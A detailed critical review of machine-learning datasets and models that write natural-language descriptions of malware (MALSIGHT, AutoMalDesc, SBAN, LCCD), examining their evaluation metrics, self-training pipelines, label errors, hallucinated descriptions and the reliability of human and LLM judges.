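Lu and colleagues built their own score, BLEURT-sum, from BLEURT, an existing model that estimates how well one sentence matches another. They fine-tuned it on 127,510 pairs of summaries based on MalS. In half of the pairs, both summaries described the same function. The other half were random mismatches. BLEURT-sum learned to predict this target for each pair:

target = 0.2 × match + 0.8 × word overlap

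"Match" is 1 if the summaries describe the same function and 0 if they don't. "Word overlap" is the average of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. These three scores, which BLEURT-sum was meant to improve on, make up four-fifths of the target's weight. Two unrelated summaries with an overlap of 0.60 therefore get a higher target (0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48) than two correct summaries of the same function that use different words and have an overlap of 0.25 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40).

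In a test of distinguishing matching pairs from random ones, BLEURT-sum scored above 0.9999 out of 1, METEOR 0.98 and BLEU 0.85. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are easy to distinguish from matching ones. Testers more often need to distinguish a correct summary from a nearly correct one, such as one that confuses encrypting files with decrypting them, and this experiment contains no such pairs.

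The evaluation is also circular, because MalT5 and BLEURT-sum were both trained on MalS, and the team produced the MalP references the same way it produced MalS. A summary in the style of MalS could score higher for its wording, and MalT5 is the only model in the comparison that was trained on that style. MALSIGHT also beats Code Llama 7B on the older metrics, which aren't trained on MalS, by 9.80 to 8.52 on BLEU and 25.11 to 24.55 on ROUGE-L. But those leads are small, and these metrics use the same references, which favour the MalS style.

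### Results on MalP

The team tested MalP with its names intact, with function names removed, and with all identifiers removed. The last form is the closest to real malware and gave these results, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| System | BLEURT-sum |
|---|---|
| MALSIGHT | 62.14 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (in the first version only) | 60.09 |
| Code Llama 7B | 56.00 |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 55.81 |
| MALSIGHT without hints | 54.98 |
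| BinT5 | 21.18 |
| CodeT5+ | 17.18 |

MalT5 has about a ninth as many parameters as Code Llama 7B, so this was a good result for 2024. It is weak evidence of how current models would perform, since they are far more capable than any in the table. When Liu and colleagues adapted MALSIGHT to compare it with their own system, they kept its method of working from the innermost functions outwards but ran it on GPT-5.4.

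Even for its time, the lead is less secure than it looks. The current version of the paper omits ChatGPT-3.5, which was two points behind on BLEURT-sum and slightly ahead on BLEU and ROUGE-L. ChatGPT-3.5 may have had an advantage, since a version of the same model drafted the references. Lu and colleagues also tried four mixtures of the two training datasets and appear to have compared them on MalP itself. The best mixture scored 62.14. The other three scored between 59.12 and 59.81, above Code Llama but below ChatGPT-3.5. For a fair test, they would have needed to choose the mixture using other data.

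BinT5's low score may partly reflect how short its summaries are. It was trained on developers' comments and wrote about 7 words per summary, compared with 35 for MALSIGHT. Even an accurate summary that short will not closely resemble a longer reference.

The team then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, testing on code with the names left in. The full system scored 66.29 on this code.

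| Training | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 66.29 | 60.05 |
| No MalS stage | 62.05 | 56.48 |
| No decompiled-code stage | 61.93 | 59.13 |

With hints, omitting either stage lowers the score by about four points, which supports the idea that the two datasets complement each other. Without hints, omitting MalS still lowers it by 3.6 points, but omitting the decompiled code lowers it by only 0.9. The functions in the second stage came with their own hints, so that stage may mainly have taught MalT5 to use hints. That stage might matter more on code without names, but Lu and colleagues report no such test.

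The hints make the largest difference, and without them MALSIGHT performs worse than Code Llama. They may also reveal some answers. MalP's functions come from public GitHub repositories, and MALSIGHT searches GitHub for the strings and system calls in each function, so the search could return the original source code, including its names. Lu and colleagues describe no step to prevent this. An analyst with a new piece of criminal malware would seldom find its source code there.

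### Comparison with human reverse engineers

The best answer to these doubts is a test on ten real malware programs. Three experienced reverse engineers discussed 79 important functions, then wrote summaries of them without starting from a model's draft. Ten people, including two beginners, then rated MALSIGHT's summaries as unusable (0), partially usable (0.5) or usable (1).

The average rating was 59.87 out of 100. The five most experienced raters gave an average of 58.14 and the beginners 64.73, so the beginners were somewhat more lenient. Lu and colleagues conclude that most of the summaries were better than partially usable, but an average can't show that, because a set in which 60% were usable and the rest worthless would score about the same.

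These summaries scored 47.22 on BLEURT-sum, about 15 points lower than on MalP. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to long functions. Almost 16% of the functions in the real malware exceeded 1,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, while most of the training functions had fewer than 300. The reference summaries could also explain part of the drop, because people wrote them for this test, which made them less familiar to the model.

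The team plotted the two sets of scores and reports that they rise together, but gives no correlation coefficient. The raters saw only MALSIGHT's summaries, so their ratings are some evidence that the system is useful but not that it is better than Code Llama.

The published examples show that summaries could be rated generously. The engineers wrote that one function escalated the virus's privileges. MALSIGHT's summary began "Set privilege", then described the function's purpose as difficult to determine and suggested that it "obtains professional information or status". Lu and colleagues call this summary high-quality. The code they print for the function ends by forcing the computer to restart, which neither summary mentions.

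## AutoMalDesc: a model that annotates its own training data

A language model wrote most of the annotations in AutoMalDesc, and unlike those in MalS, they had no human review. Apostu and colleagues, at CrowdStrike and the University of Bucharest, released the dataset in November 2025. They trained the model on 900 annotated scripts and had it annotate 157,126 more. They then discarded any output that failed automatic checks and trained a second version of the model on the rest. An analyst spending five minutes per script would need about 13,000 hours to annotate those 157,126 scripts. The model took about a day on at least 160 graphics processors.

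Researchers call this method self-training. Its best-known danger is confirmation bias, in which a model makes a wrong prediction, learns from it as if it were correct, and becomes more confident in the mistake. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) retrained malware detectors on their own predictions, and they also call this problem "self-poisoning".

### The 900 seed scripts

The process started with a seed set of 900 scripts from VirusTotal, 548 malicious and 352 benign. Of these, 234 are in JavaScript, and Bash, Batch, PowerShell and Python have 166 or 167 each. The team checked the malicious and benign labels with pattern-matching rules, sandbox runs and experts who read both the script and its sandbox report. These checks are better evidence of whether a script is malicious than an antivirus vote or a README.

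The descriptions are less well supported than the labels. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, generated them from each script, its label and the suspicious behaviours listed in its sandbox report. Apostu and colleagues call the seed set "expert-curated", but the expert review they describe covers only the labels.

The team tried five versions of the instructions for writing these descriptions. With the fourth, the model described about a quarter of the harmless scripts as malicious. The final version states that the label is "100% accurate and trustworthy", requires the description to agree with it and forbids any expression of uncertainty. This made such errors less common, but it also means that a description cannot be used to detect a wrong label. If a backup script were wrongly labeled malicious, the model would have to describe it as malicious.

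### From 157,126 scripts to 101,277

The team fine-tuned Llama on the seed set to produce the first annotator, V1. For each new script, V1 received only the code and a one-sentence instruction, with no label or sandbox report. It produced a label, a description and the name of the scripting language. The team repeated this at three settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They then used four checks to decide which scripts to keep.

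| Reason for removal | Scripts removed |
|---|---|
| Output empty, cut off or incomplete | 16,937 |
| Label changed with the temperature | About 20,000 to 22,000 |
| Model less than 90% confident in its label | About 16,000 to 19,000 |
| Description and label disagreed | 219 |

The ranges are estimates. The checks for changing labels and for confidence together removed 38,693 scripts, but Apostu and colleagues report the loss from changing labels as a percentage (14.28%) without giving the total it refers to, and they give no figure for the confidence check.

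The format check finds failed answers but doesn't test whether the others are right. Repeating the task at several temperatures catches guesses, because a nearly undecided model will often change its answer. The confidence check also removes close calls, using the probability that V1 gave to its label. But most of these probabilities were near 100%, and the team acknowledges that language models tend to be overconfident. Stricter thresholds would have removed up to about 35% of the scripts and made the remaining malware less varied.

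For the final check, the team used Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to classify each script as malicious or benign from its description alone. They removed the script if this classification differed from V1's label. This catches contradictions, such as a description of an ordinary installer with the label "malicious".

The checks kept 87% of the Python scripts but only 54% of those in JavaScript and PowerShell. Length may be one reason, since the team had trouble fitting long scripts in those two languages into the model's input.

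### Errors that pass every check

An IT department might use a script to install remote-support software on office computers without interrupting anyone. V1 could mistake this script for malware and describe how an attacker takes control of the machines. The output would be complete, and V1 could give the same label at all three temperatures, with 98% confidence, because the code resembles malware. Phi, given a description of an attack, would also classify it as malicious. The script would then enter the training set, and the next model would learn to make the same mistake.

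None of the four checks compares V1's answer with outside evidence about the script. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes that models repeat when answering trivia and science questions. They classed an error as "self-consistent" if a model gave the same wrong answer in 15 further attempts. Larger models made fewer other errors, but as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. A method that looks for variation between answers was about as good as chance at detecting self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse.

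When one model made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A second model that read the scripts might therefore catch many of V1's confident mistakes, but AutoMalDesc's second model, Phi, receives only V1's description.

The details of the descriptions also go unchecked. V1 wrote a description at each temperature, but the team compared only the labels and kept the description from the middle temperature. A description that correctly presents a script as malware can pass even if it names the wrong target and method.

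The published number of malicious Python scripts rises from 7,395 before filtering to 7,827 afterwards, which is impossible if the labels stayed the same and the checks only removed scripts. A note attributes both counts to CrowdStrike's automatic rules, but the later one probably uses V1's labels. If so, V1 labelled at least 432 Python scripts malicious that the rules had labelled benign. The team considers those rules unreliable, so V1 may often have been right about these scripts.

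Training on confident errors does not always do much harm. *MILES* (2026) describes a system that learns from its own attempts at reasoning problems. It reports 60.33% accuracy on competition mathematics when the system learned from all its confident answers, and 60.00% when it learned only from those that were correct. But mistakes in mathematics may be more scattered than those of a malware model that wrongly flags a whole type of administrative script. In the AndroTruth experiments, such patterned errors did more damage than the same number of random ones.

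V1 labeled 89.3% of the test scripts correctly before any filtering, and the labels that passed the checks are probably more accurate. Apostu and colleagues don't report by how much. They could have found out by applying the same checks to the test scripts, whose correct labels they know.

### Better malware detection

The team trained the second annotator, V2, on the seed set and V1's filtered output. They tested it on 3,636 other scripts, whose labels were checked in the same way as the seed set's. The table shows the percentage of scripts that each model correctly classified as malicious or benign.

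| Language | Original Llama | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 92.4 | 93.2 | 96.3 |
| Batch | 52.7 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| JavaScript | 90.8 | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| PowerShell | 94.2 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Python | 89.8 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| All scripts | 83.1 | 89.3 | 91.5 |

Batch, an old Windows scripting language, accounts for about four-fifths of the overall gain. On the other four languages together, accuracy rose only from about 92% to 94%. Of the 820 Batch scripts, 594 were benign, so a model that always answered "benign" would have scored 72%. Llama's original score on Batch, which Apostu and colleagues call "near-random", was much lower because the model flagged too many harmless scripts as malicious. It made 388 mistakes on Batch, and at least 162 of them were these false alarms, since only 226 of the scripts were malicious. Most of the improvement came in the first round, after training on 167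 Batch scripts with carefully checked labels.

V2 changed V1's label on 159 test scripts, 110 of them from malicious to benign and 49 from benign to malicious. Apostu and colleagues describe all of these changes as corrections, but about 40 must have been wrong, because 159 corrections would have raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, twice the actual increase. Their significance test compares the 110 with the 49, so it shows that V2 labeled fewer scripts malicious, not that it was more accurate. The same test comparing the roughly 120 right changes with the 40 wrong ones would still give a clear result, so the improvement is probably real.

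A third round brought almost no improvement. V2 annotated about 250,000 scripts, but its labels varied so much at the highest temperature that the consistency check would have removed about half of the output. The team dropped that temperature and trained V3, which reached 91.53%, the same as V2. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), a study of cloud photographs, suggests one possible reason for such a plateau. Its pseudo-labels that passed a confidence threshold were highly accurate but mostly covered images that the model could already classify, so they taught it little.

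### No clear gain in the descriptions

To compare the descriptions, the team chose about 215 scripts, all smaller than 3 kilobytes. Human judges read V1's and V2's descriptions of the same script, without knowing which model wrote which, and picked the better one or called them equal.

They had no clear preference between V1 and V2, but the paper contains two different sets of figures. The results table gives 46.26% for V1 and 44.85% for V2 with 19 ties, which fits 99 wins to 96. The text gives V1 54 wins to 53, a share of 50.46%, with 9 ties. The text may describe an earlier stage of the study. Both sets remain in the conference version that Apostu and colleagues published in March 2026.

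With only 195 votes, the study could have missed a modest improvement or decline, so the near-tie does not prove that the descriptions were equally good. By a rule of thumb in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), that many votes are enough to reliably detect a difference only if one side wins about 62% of them.

The judges also found 27 hallucinations (invented claims), 13 in V1's descriptions and 14 in V2's. If no description had more than one, between 6% and 12% of the descriptions contained a hallucination, depending on which set of figures is right. At V1's rate, 6,000 to 11,000 of the 101,277 training descriptions would contain one. This is a rough estimate, because the judges read descriptions of short scripts and the filter may have removed some bad descriptions. For Batch scripts, where V2 was better than V1 at detecting malware, hallucinations rose from 3 with V1 to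 8 with V2.

V2's descriptions were more fluent than V1's but also more dramatic. They sometimes called scripts "formidable threats", and they overstated the risks of benign ones. The judges often preferred V1's plainer descriptions of benign scripts. Yet V2 labelled fewer test scripts malicious than V1 did.

Apostu and colleagues then gave the same task to six language models.

| Judge | Preferred V1 (%) | Preferred V2 (%) |
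|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 56.22 | 43.78 |
| Mixtral | 52.07 | 47.93 |
| GPT-4o | 51.15 | 48.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.85 | 51.15 |
| Claude 3.7 | 47.57 | 52.43 |
| GPT-5 | 47.47 | 52.53 |

The six judges split evenly between the two versions. All six results fall between 43% and 57%, the range that would contain about 95 of 100 results if a judge chose by tossing a coin 215 times. Phi didn't finish the task, so its result, the most lopsided of the six, rests on fewer comparisons. Llama's choices were circular, since in separate comparisons it preferred V1 to the original model, V2 to V1, and the original model to V2, each time by a small margin.

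The test's design made clear results less likely. Unlike the human judges, the models had to name a winner even when they gave both descriptions the same score. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority choice, and one judge tended to favour whichever answer came first. Apostu and colleagues don't say whether they varied the order for the language models. Their scoring guide also awards points for detail and precise terminology but deducts none for invented claims.

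Newer LLM judges may not be more reliable. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested judges on three tasks, including rating summaries of ordinary code. The best judges from earlier studies agreed with the human panel less closely than one of the panel's own members did, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. LLM judges can do better when the question is more specific. In *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025), a manual check of 350 assessments of malware reports found mismatched scores in only 8 (2.3%).

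Better labels did not bring measurably better descriptions. Four of the six judges preferred the original Llama's descriptions to V2's, again by small margins, although Llama had much longer instructions. Labels and descriptions can still improve together in individual cases. For example, Llama and V1 both mistook a malicious JavaScript file for a harmless tool that displays Flash content, while V2 identified an attack that infects visitors to a web page. But the filter selects scripts by their labels, regardless of how accurate the descriptions are, so V2 learned to write from V1's descriptions, including any details V1 had made up.

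### Phrases copied from sandbox reports

Sandbox reports use standard phrases such as "Writes registry keys" (the registry is where Windows stores its settings) and "Modifies proxy settings". More than 50 of the seed descriptions contain such phrases word for word, because the model that wrote them had the reports. More than 1,300 of V1's descriptions do too, although V1 never received reports on those scripts. Apostu and colleagues present this as successful transfer of knowledge from the sandbox. They say V1 learned to recognise from code alone what a sandbox finds by running it, which saves time and works even when a script would not run properly in a sandbox.

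That is plausible for "Executes a shell command", which occurs 7 times in the seed descriptions and 214 times in V1's, since the command is usually visible in the code. It is less certain for "Writes data to a remote process", which occurs 10 times in the seed descriptions and 141 times in V1's. In a sandbox report, the phrase means that the script did this. In V1's description, it may be a correct inference from the code or just a phrase that often accompanied similar scripts in training. The seed descriptions include facts from the sandbox that a reader might not be able to find in the script, so they may have taught V1 to make claims without evidence in the code. *HalluLens* (2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on new facts encouraged models to hallucinate.

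V1 does not seem to have repeated the phrases indiscriminately, since they appear in just over 1% of its descriptions, compared with about 6% of the seed descriptions. Apostu and colleagues counted the matches without checking whether they were true, so it is unclear how many V1 made up. Running a few hundred of the 1,300 scripts in a sandbox would give a good estimate.

A true statement about a program's behavior can still mislead. A public report from ANY.RUN, a commercial sandbox, includes the line "Reads internet explorer settings" for a session in which Internet Explorer itself read the settings and no process was malicious. AutoMalDesc's seed descriptions contain a similar phrase about "sensitive" Internet Explorer settings, which a reader could easily take as a sign of an attack in a description that allows no uncertainty.

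## SBAN: large-scale automatic annotation and an outside audit

AutoMalDesc discarded more than a third of its model's output before training on it. *SBAN*, a dataset about 36 times as large, provides a machine-written description for every sample. Jelodar, Meymani and colleagues at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, University of New Brunswick, published it in October 2025. It lists about 676,000 malware samples and 2.95 million benign ones. The name stands for source code, binary, assembly and natural-language description, the four forms in which each program should appear. With all four, a model could learn to describe a program from its assembly alone, or to turn assembly back into source code.

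### What SBAN contains

The counts in Jelodar and colleagues' tables contradict their statement that each sample comes in all four forms. "Code" here means either original source or decompiled code.

| Collection | Code and description | Assembly | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLangKode | 468,679 | 5,974 | 13,299 |
| BODMAS | 93,711 | 92,317 | 88,605 |
| SOREL-20M | 81,584 | 81,177 | 79,166 |
| DikeDataset | 17,431 | 12,138 | 11,726 |
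| MalwareBazaar | 14,746 | 14,051 | 13,973 |
| **All malware** | **676,151** | **205,657** | **206,769** |
| ExeBench (benign) | 2,800,000 | 2,800,000 | 2,800,000 |
| CodeNet (benign) | 152,853 | 152,818 | 152,819 |

Only about 30% of the malware samples have a binary. Almost all the samples without one come from xLangKode, which supplies 69% of the malware but has binaries for less than 3% of its samples. In the other four collections, 93% of the samples have a binary. A researcher who needs all four forms can therefore use at most about 206,000 malware samples.

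The SBAN paper doesn't describe xLangKode, except in a footnote saying that Jelodar and colleagues developed it themselves and had no space for details. Readers therefore can't tell where the code came from or how anyone decided it was malicious. In *Can Small GenAI Language Models Rival Large Language Models*, an overlapping team (Meymani, Jelodar and colleagues, 2025) writes that SBAN includes AI-generated code, whereas the SBAN paper calls the samples "real-world software". The generated code may be in xLangKode, since that is the only part without a published description, but neither paper confirms this.

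The documentation has other errors. The paper gives the number of malware samples as 541,000 in one passage, 672,000 in another and 676,151 in the table. ExeBench, a collection of C functions, supplies 95% of the benign samples, but the paper's citation for it points to an unrelated benchmark on extreme Earth events.

The benign and malicious samples also differ in ways unrelated to harm, which is a more serious problem for anyone training a malware detector. The benign samples are original source code, with the programmers' own function and variable names. BODMAS, SOREL-20M, DikeDataset and MalwareBazaar supply binaries, so most of their code comes from a decompiler and has names like `FUN_00401000`. A model could separate these groups by the names alone.

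Even the malware collections are easy to tell apart. In *MalwareDatasetClassification*, canalan, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, trained a classifier to identify which of the four documented collections a malware sample came from. It was right for 92.5% of held-out samples using only the code, and for about 94% using all four forms. Always guessing BODMAS would have been right about half the time. These collections all went through the same processing, so telling decompiled malware from ordinary source code is probably even easier.

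### How a binary becomes a description

For malware without source code, Jelodar and colleagues decompiled the binaries with Ghidra and IDA Pro, another reverse-engineering tool. They then used Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, to rewrite the code in a standard format and to find reused code. They also stored each binary as hexadecimal text and extracted its assembly. Finally, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct wrote comments, which appear to be the dataset's descriptions.

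That model has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the one that wrote AutoMalDesc's seed descriptions. Jelodar and colleagues don't specify what input their model received. It was probably the code, because the number of descriptions in each collection equals the number of code files but not the number of binaries.

A language model that rewrites code can change what the program does, leave parts out, or reply with advice instead of code. Some of the "source code" in SBAN looks like a chatbot's reply. Even after some cleaning, canalan found the words "your code" in 572 code fields and "code goes" in 140. A decompiler would not normally produce such phrases, though a few could be text from the original programs.

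The processing may also have produced different versions of the same file. canalan found 520 sample IDs in both BODMAS and MalwareBazaar. None of these pairs had identical code, and only a quarter had identical binaries. Either the IDs do not reliably identify a file or SBAN's processing altered the two copies differently. BODMAS and SOREL-20M share 806 IDs, for which 91% of the code is identical. A random split could therefore put the same code in both the training and test sets.

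Jelodar and colleagues describe three checks on the malware. They used a language model to judge whether the decompiled code was coherent, another model to measure how similar it was to the original source code, and antivirus engines including Bitdefender and Kaspersky to scan the samples. The source code comparison is puzzling, since the team decompiled these programs because no source code was available. They do not report how many samples failed any check.

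The SBAN team further pre-trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 2.8 million of the dataset's benign code samples, with no malware, and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity fell, as expected after further training on similar code. The team considered a separate test set unnecessary, so some of the improvement may be memorization. The experiment also did not test whether SBAN's descriptions are useful.

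### Who wrote the descriptions

On its download page, *SBAN Dataset* (2025), the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity states that domain experts "wrote or verified" the descriptions. In the paper, Jelodar and colleagues write that language models generated the descriptions and may have introduced errors or hallucinations, and they mention no expert review.

The paper is more believable, because checking 3.6 million descriptions at one minute each would take one person about 60,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work. Experts may have checked a small sample, but neither the page nor the paper reports how many descriptions they read or what they found.

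The page's claim has already influenced other research. In the bachelor's thesis *Can LLMs Consistently Describe Programs Across Source Code, Assembly, and Binary Representations?* (Delft University of Technology), Berzins (2026) calls SBAN's texts "human reference descriptions". Berzins had Qwen3.5-2B describe programs from their source code, assembly and binaries, then compared the results with SBAN's texts. The descriptions based on source code were closest, by a small margin. Berzins suggests that this is because the three forms reveal different amounts about a program's meaning. But if an older Qwen model wrote SBAN's texts from the same source code, the newer model's source-based descriptions would probably be closest even if the other forms revealed just as much.

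### The Delft audit

Folkertsma (2026), a second Delft student, tested the labels directly in *LLM-driven Malware Analysis across Code Representations*. Folkertsma had planned to use SBAN to compare how well a model detects malware in different forms of code, but so many of the samples were unusable that the thesis became partly an audit of the dataset.

Folkertsma chose the MalwareBazaar part because its malware is recent. MalwareBazaar is a public repository where security researchers share malware, and SBAN's tables count all 14,746 samples from it as malware. But in the downloaded files, each sample also has a "final label" of malware, benign or unknown, and a short text giving evidence for that label.

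About 36% of the samples lacked code, evidence or both. In 20.5%, only the code was missing, and a message such as a request to paste in the full source code appeared in its place. These samples still had evidence and often a label, so a model had evidently described the programs' behaviour without having their code.

The 20.5% may be too high, because Folkertsma identified the placeholders by searching for fixed phrases, including "here", "corrected" and "additional", and genuine comments containing these words would also have matched. But phrases such as "paste the full source code" are hard to explain as genuine comments, and even a few hundred invented descriptions would show that SBAN's pipeline did not stop when its input was missing.

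Folkertsma used an LLM judge to check 1,000 samples that had code, 500 labelled malware and 500 labelled benign. Given the code, the evidence and the label, the judge decided whether the code showed what the evidence described and whether the label was justified. It rated 59% of the labels incorrect.

Most of the errors were in the malware labels. Folkertsma writes in the conclusion that about 98% of the malware labels were incorrect, which is 490 of the 500. Since 590 labels were incorrect in total, the other 100 must have been benign labels, an error rate of 20%.

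One sentence in the body of the thesis describes 98% of the malware labels as correct instead of wrong. This must be a slip, because if 490 of the malware labels had been correct, at most 510 of the 1,000 labels (51%) could have been wrong. Folkertsma also had to process more than 10,000 samples, some of them from BODMAS, to find 121 malware labels that the judge accepted.

The 59% depends on Folkertsma's decision to sample equal numbers of each label, so it does not estimate the error rate for the whole MalwareBazaar part, although the thesis presents it that way. If 10% of all the labels were "malware", the same per-label error rates would make 28% of the labels wrong, and if 90% were "malware", 90% would be wrong. The thesis does not give the actual proportions.

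### How far to trust the judge

The judge was Qwen3.5 9B, compressed to fit on the available hardware. This compression stores each parameter less precisely, which can make a model somewhat less accurate. No person checked any of its verdicts.

Folkertsma ran the judge three times on the same samples and got the same verdict each time for about 99% of them. This makes the experiment repeatable, but a judge can be consistently wrong. The model also ran at a low temperature, so its answers would have varied little anyway. Folkertsma argues that the judge should be reliable because it is newer and larger than the Qwen model used to build SBAN. That is reasonable, but models from the same family may also make the same mistakes.

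The uneven split is a reason for caution, because a judge that classified almost all decompiled code as harmless would reject nearly every malware label and accept most of the benign ones, which is roughly what happened. To check for this bias, Folkertsma could have given the judge code that an expert had confirmed as plainly malicious and counted how often the judge agreed.

If a rejected benign label means that the code looked malicious, then the judge saw malicious code in 20% of the samples labelled benign but only 2% of those labelled malware. That would make SBAN's labels worse than random, which would be strange. More likely, the judge sometimes rejected a label that could have been right because the evidence attached to it was wrong. The instructions made this easy to do, since they asked about the evidence and the label together.

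The audit is still good evidence that the code, the evidence and the labels often do not match, though its exact percentages are much less certain. The placeholders alone show that something went wrong, and anyone can find them without a judge.

### True of the file but not visible in the text

The judge assessed whether the text in the dataset justifies the label, but it could not determine whether the original file was malicious. Folkertsma considered looking the files up on MalwareBazaar, but SBAN's processing had changed their hashes.

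The samples' source is strong evidence that the files themselves are malware. MalwareBazaar exists to collect malware, and Bai and colleagues note in a comparison of datasets that it has no benign samples for contrast. A few of the 1,000 samples may have been harmless, but nearly all were probably malware, including those labelled benign.

| Label in SBAN | Correct for the file? | Justified by the text, according to the judge |
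|---|---|---|
| Malware | Almost always | 2% |
| Benign | Almost never | About 80% |

On these figures, only about 10 of the 1,000 labels are both correct for the file and justified by the text. About 490 correctly mark a file as malware, although the judge found no support for this in the code. About 400 more mark a malicious file as benign because the code shown looks harmless.

Malicious files can have harmless-looking text for many ordinary reasons. For example, if a program's password-stealing code is encrypted until the program runs, the decompiler might recover only the code for resizing a window. The label "malware" is correct for the file, but a model trained on this example would learn that resizing windows is a sign of malware. In a test, a model that correctly called the code harmless would be marked wrong.

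Labelling the example "benign" causes a different problem, because a model could learn to approve a program whenever its harmful part is hidden. A dataset could avoid both problems by recording a verdict on the file, with its source, separately from a judgement on whether the text contains evidence of harm. The second judgement would need a "cannot tell" option.

SBAN seems to have mixed up these two questions during processing. Jelodar and colleagues write that they decompiled the files and then used a "hybrid framework" to classify each one as malware or benign. The benign labels probably came from this step, because labels taken from the repository would all have been "malware". Folkertsma also found that samples with no evidence were labeled "unknown", which suggests that the label came from the generated evidence and not from MalwareBazaar.

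The confusion also affected Folkertsma's own experiment. After the audit, Folkertsma tested a model on the 121 accepted malware samples and an equal number of benign ones. The benign samples apparently came from the same cleaned data, so they were probably malicious files with harmless-looking text. If the model had recognised one of them as malware, its answer would have been marked wrong.

A test by Meymani and colleagues seems at first to contradict the audit. They had five fairly small language models classify 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign samples from SBAN. The models detected between 66% and 95% of the malware. One that detected 94% labelled almost everything as malware and correctly classified only 14% of the benign samples. But Microsoft's Phi-4-mini correctly classified 91% of the malware and 81% of the benign samples.

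The two tests probably used very different samples. If Meymani and colleagues sampled uniformly from all of SBAN's malware, about 3,470 of their 5,000 malicious samples came from xLangKode and only about 110 from MalwareBazaar. Their benign samples presumably came from ExeBench and CodeNet, so differences between decompiled and ordinary code may also have helped the models' scores. The purpose of the code in xLangKode may well be easier to recognize, but the high scores are hard to interpret without documentation of that collection.

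### Two hundred samples labelled by experts

In April 2026, SBAN's own group published a study with human labels for a small part of the malware, the 200 samples that Bai and colleagues had experts sort into categories. The experts did not see any model's answers.

Their kappa of 0.74 suggests that the code usually gave them some basis for choosing a label. However, the rules required them to choose exactly one malware category, with no option for "benign" or "cannot tell", so their labels do not show how many samples looked harmless. An expert who saw only code for resizing a window would still have had to pick a category, and "trojan", the broadest category and the most common answer, would have been an obvious choice. Bai and colleagues do not report how many samples they dropped because the experts could not agree.

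The study also includes little information about the part of SBAN that Folkertsma audited. A random draw of 200 samples from all the malware would include about 139 from xLangKode and only four or five from MalwareBazaar.

Bai and colleagues used the expert labels to score four language models. GPT-4.1 was right for 71% of the samples, a Qwen model for 69.5%, GPT-5.1 for 67.5% and Code Llama for 42%. They then combined the answers of the best three models. A majority vote was right for 74%, and a method that gave better models more weight and grouped similar categories was right for 75%.

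The elaborate method labeled only two more of the 200 samples correctly than a simple vote did. The team had also used those 200 samples to set the method's weights, and had revised the method after an earlier version scored 72.5%. So there is no good evidence that it is better than a simple vote. Even a score of 75% is only 12 points better than always answering "trojan", and the models did much worse on the rarer categories. When every category counts equally, both methods score 0.48 out of 1.

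The team then tried five other ways of wording the question and concluded that scores typically changed by less than 3% to 5%. But in their published results, GPT-4.1 scored 71% in the main test and between 14% and 17% with the new wordings. Some of the figures can't come from the expert set of 200 samples. Qwen's accuracy was 85.2% with four of the wordings, which would mean 170.4 correct answers out of 200. The team must have used different data for at least part of this test, so the test doesn't show how much the wording matters on the expert set.

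A retitled version of the paper also uses the combined models' answers as pseudo-labels to train a smaller model. According to its abstract, the results show better agreement with those pseudo-labels, not independently verified accuracy. The 200 expert-labeled samples are useful for spotting large differences between models, but they are too few to check a dataset of 676,000.

### LCCD: labels from outside, text from models

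LCCD, a newer dataset, keeps the label separate from the model that writes the text. *LCC-LLM* (Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues, 2026) presented it in May 2026, together with a malware analysis system trained on it. The dataset has 34,692 Windows programs from DikeDataset and MalwareBazaar, two of SBAN's sources. The MalwareBazaar samples date from January 2020 to January 2026.

Nearly all of the programs have assembly, and 94% have decompiled code. Each program is also listed with its SHA-256 hash, so other researchers can look the file up and check its label, which Folkertsma could not do with SBAN. But only 982 of the programs, or 2.8%, are benign, so a detector that called everything malicious would be right 97% of the time.

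Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues took family names for the DikeDataset samples from an older dataset. For the rest, they searched MalwareBazaar's reports and the sandbox results linked from them. If these did not identify a family, they looked for a known sample that imported the same system functions in the same order. They acknowledge that such a match does not prove a shared family. It could easily mislead for packed programs, because two unrelated programs packed with the same tool may have identical imports. The researchers do not report how many labels depend on this method.

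They used AVClass to standardise the names and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to assign each family to a broader category, such as ransomware. People checked a random sample of the category assignments. They kept samples without a clear family or category in the dataset as "unknown" rather than forcing a choice.

The written material consists of 183,070 questions and answers about the programs. Templates produced 53% of them. A language model produced the rest by taking three roles in turn. As "Architect", it planned the analysis, and as "Analyst", it wrote a report. As "Judge", it compared the report with the plan and the known label, then wrote the final version.

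Because the Judge has access to the label, it can correct a report that names the wrong family. But, as with AutoMalDesc's seed descriptions, it can also make a report agree with a label that the code does not support.

The team then checked automatically for missing sections, broken formatting, labels that did not match the earlier steps, and refusals to discuss malicious code. When a model refused, the team discarded the answer and tried again. These checks find incomplete answers, but none compares a report's claims with an independent analysis of the program. Apart from the spot checks on categories, Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues describe no human review. They are open about this on the download page, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology's *LCC-LLM* (2026), which lists the text as "AI-generated analysis".

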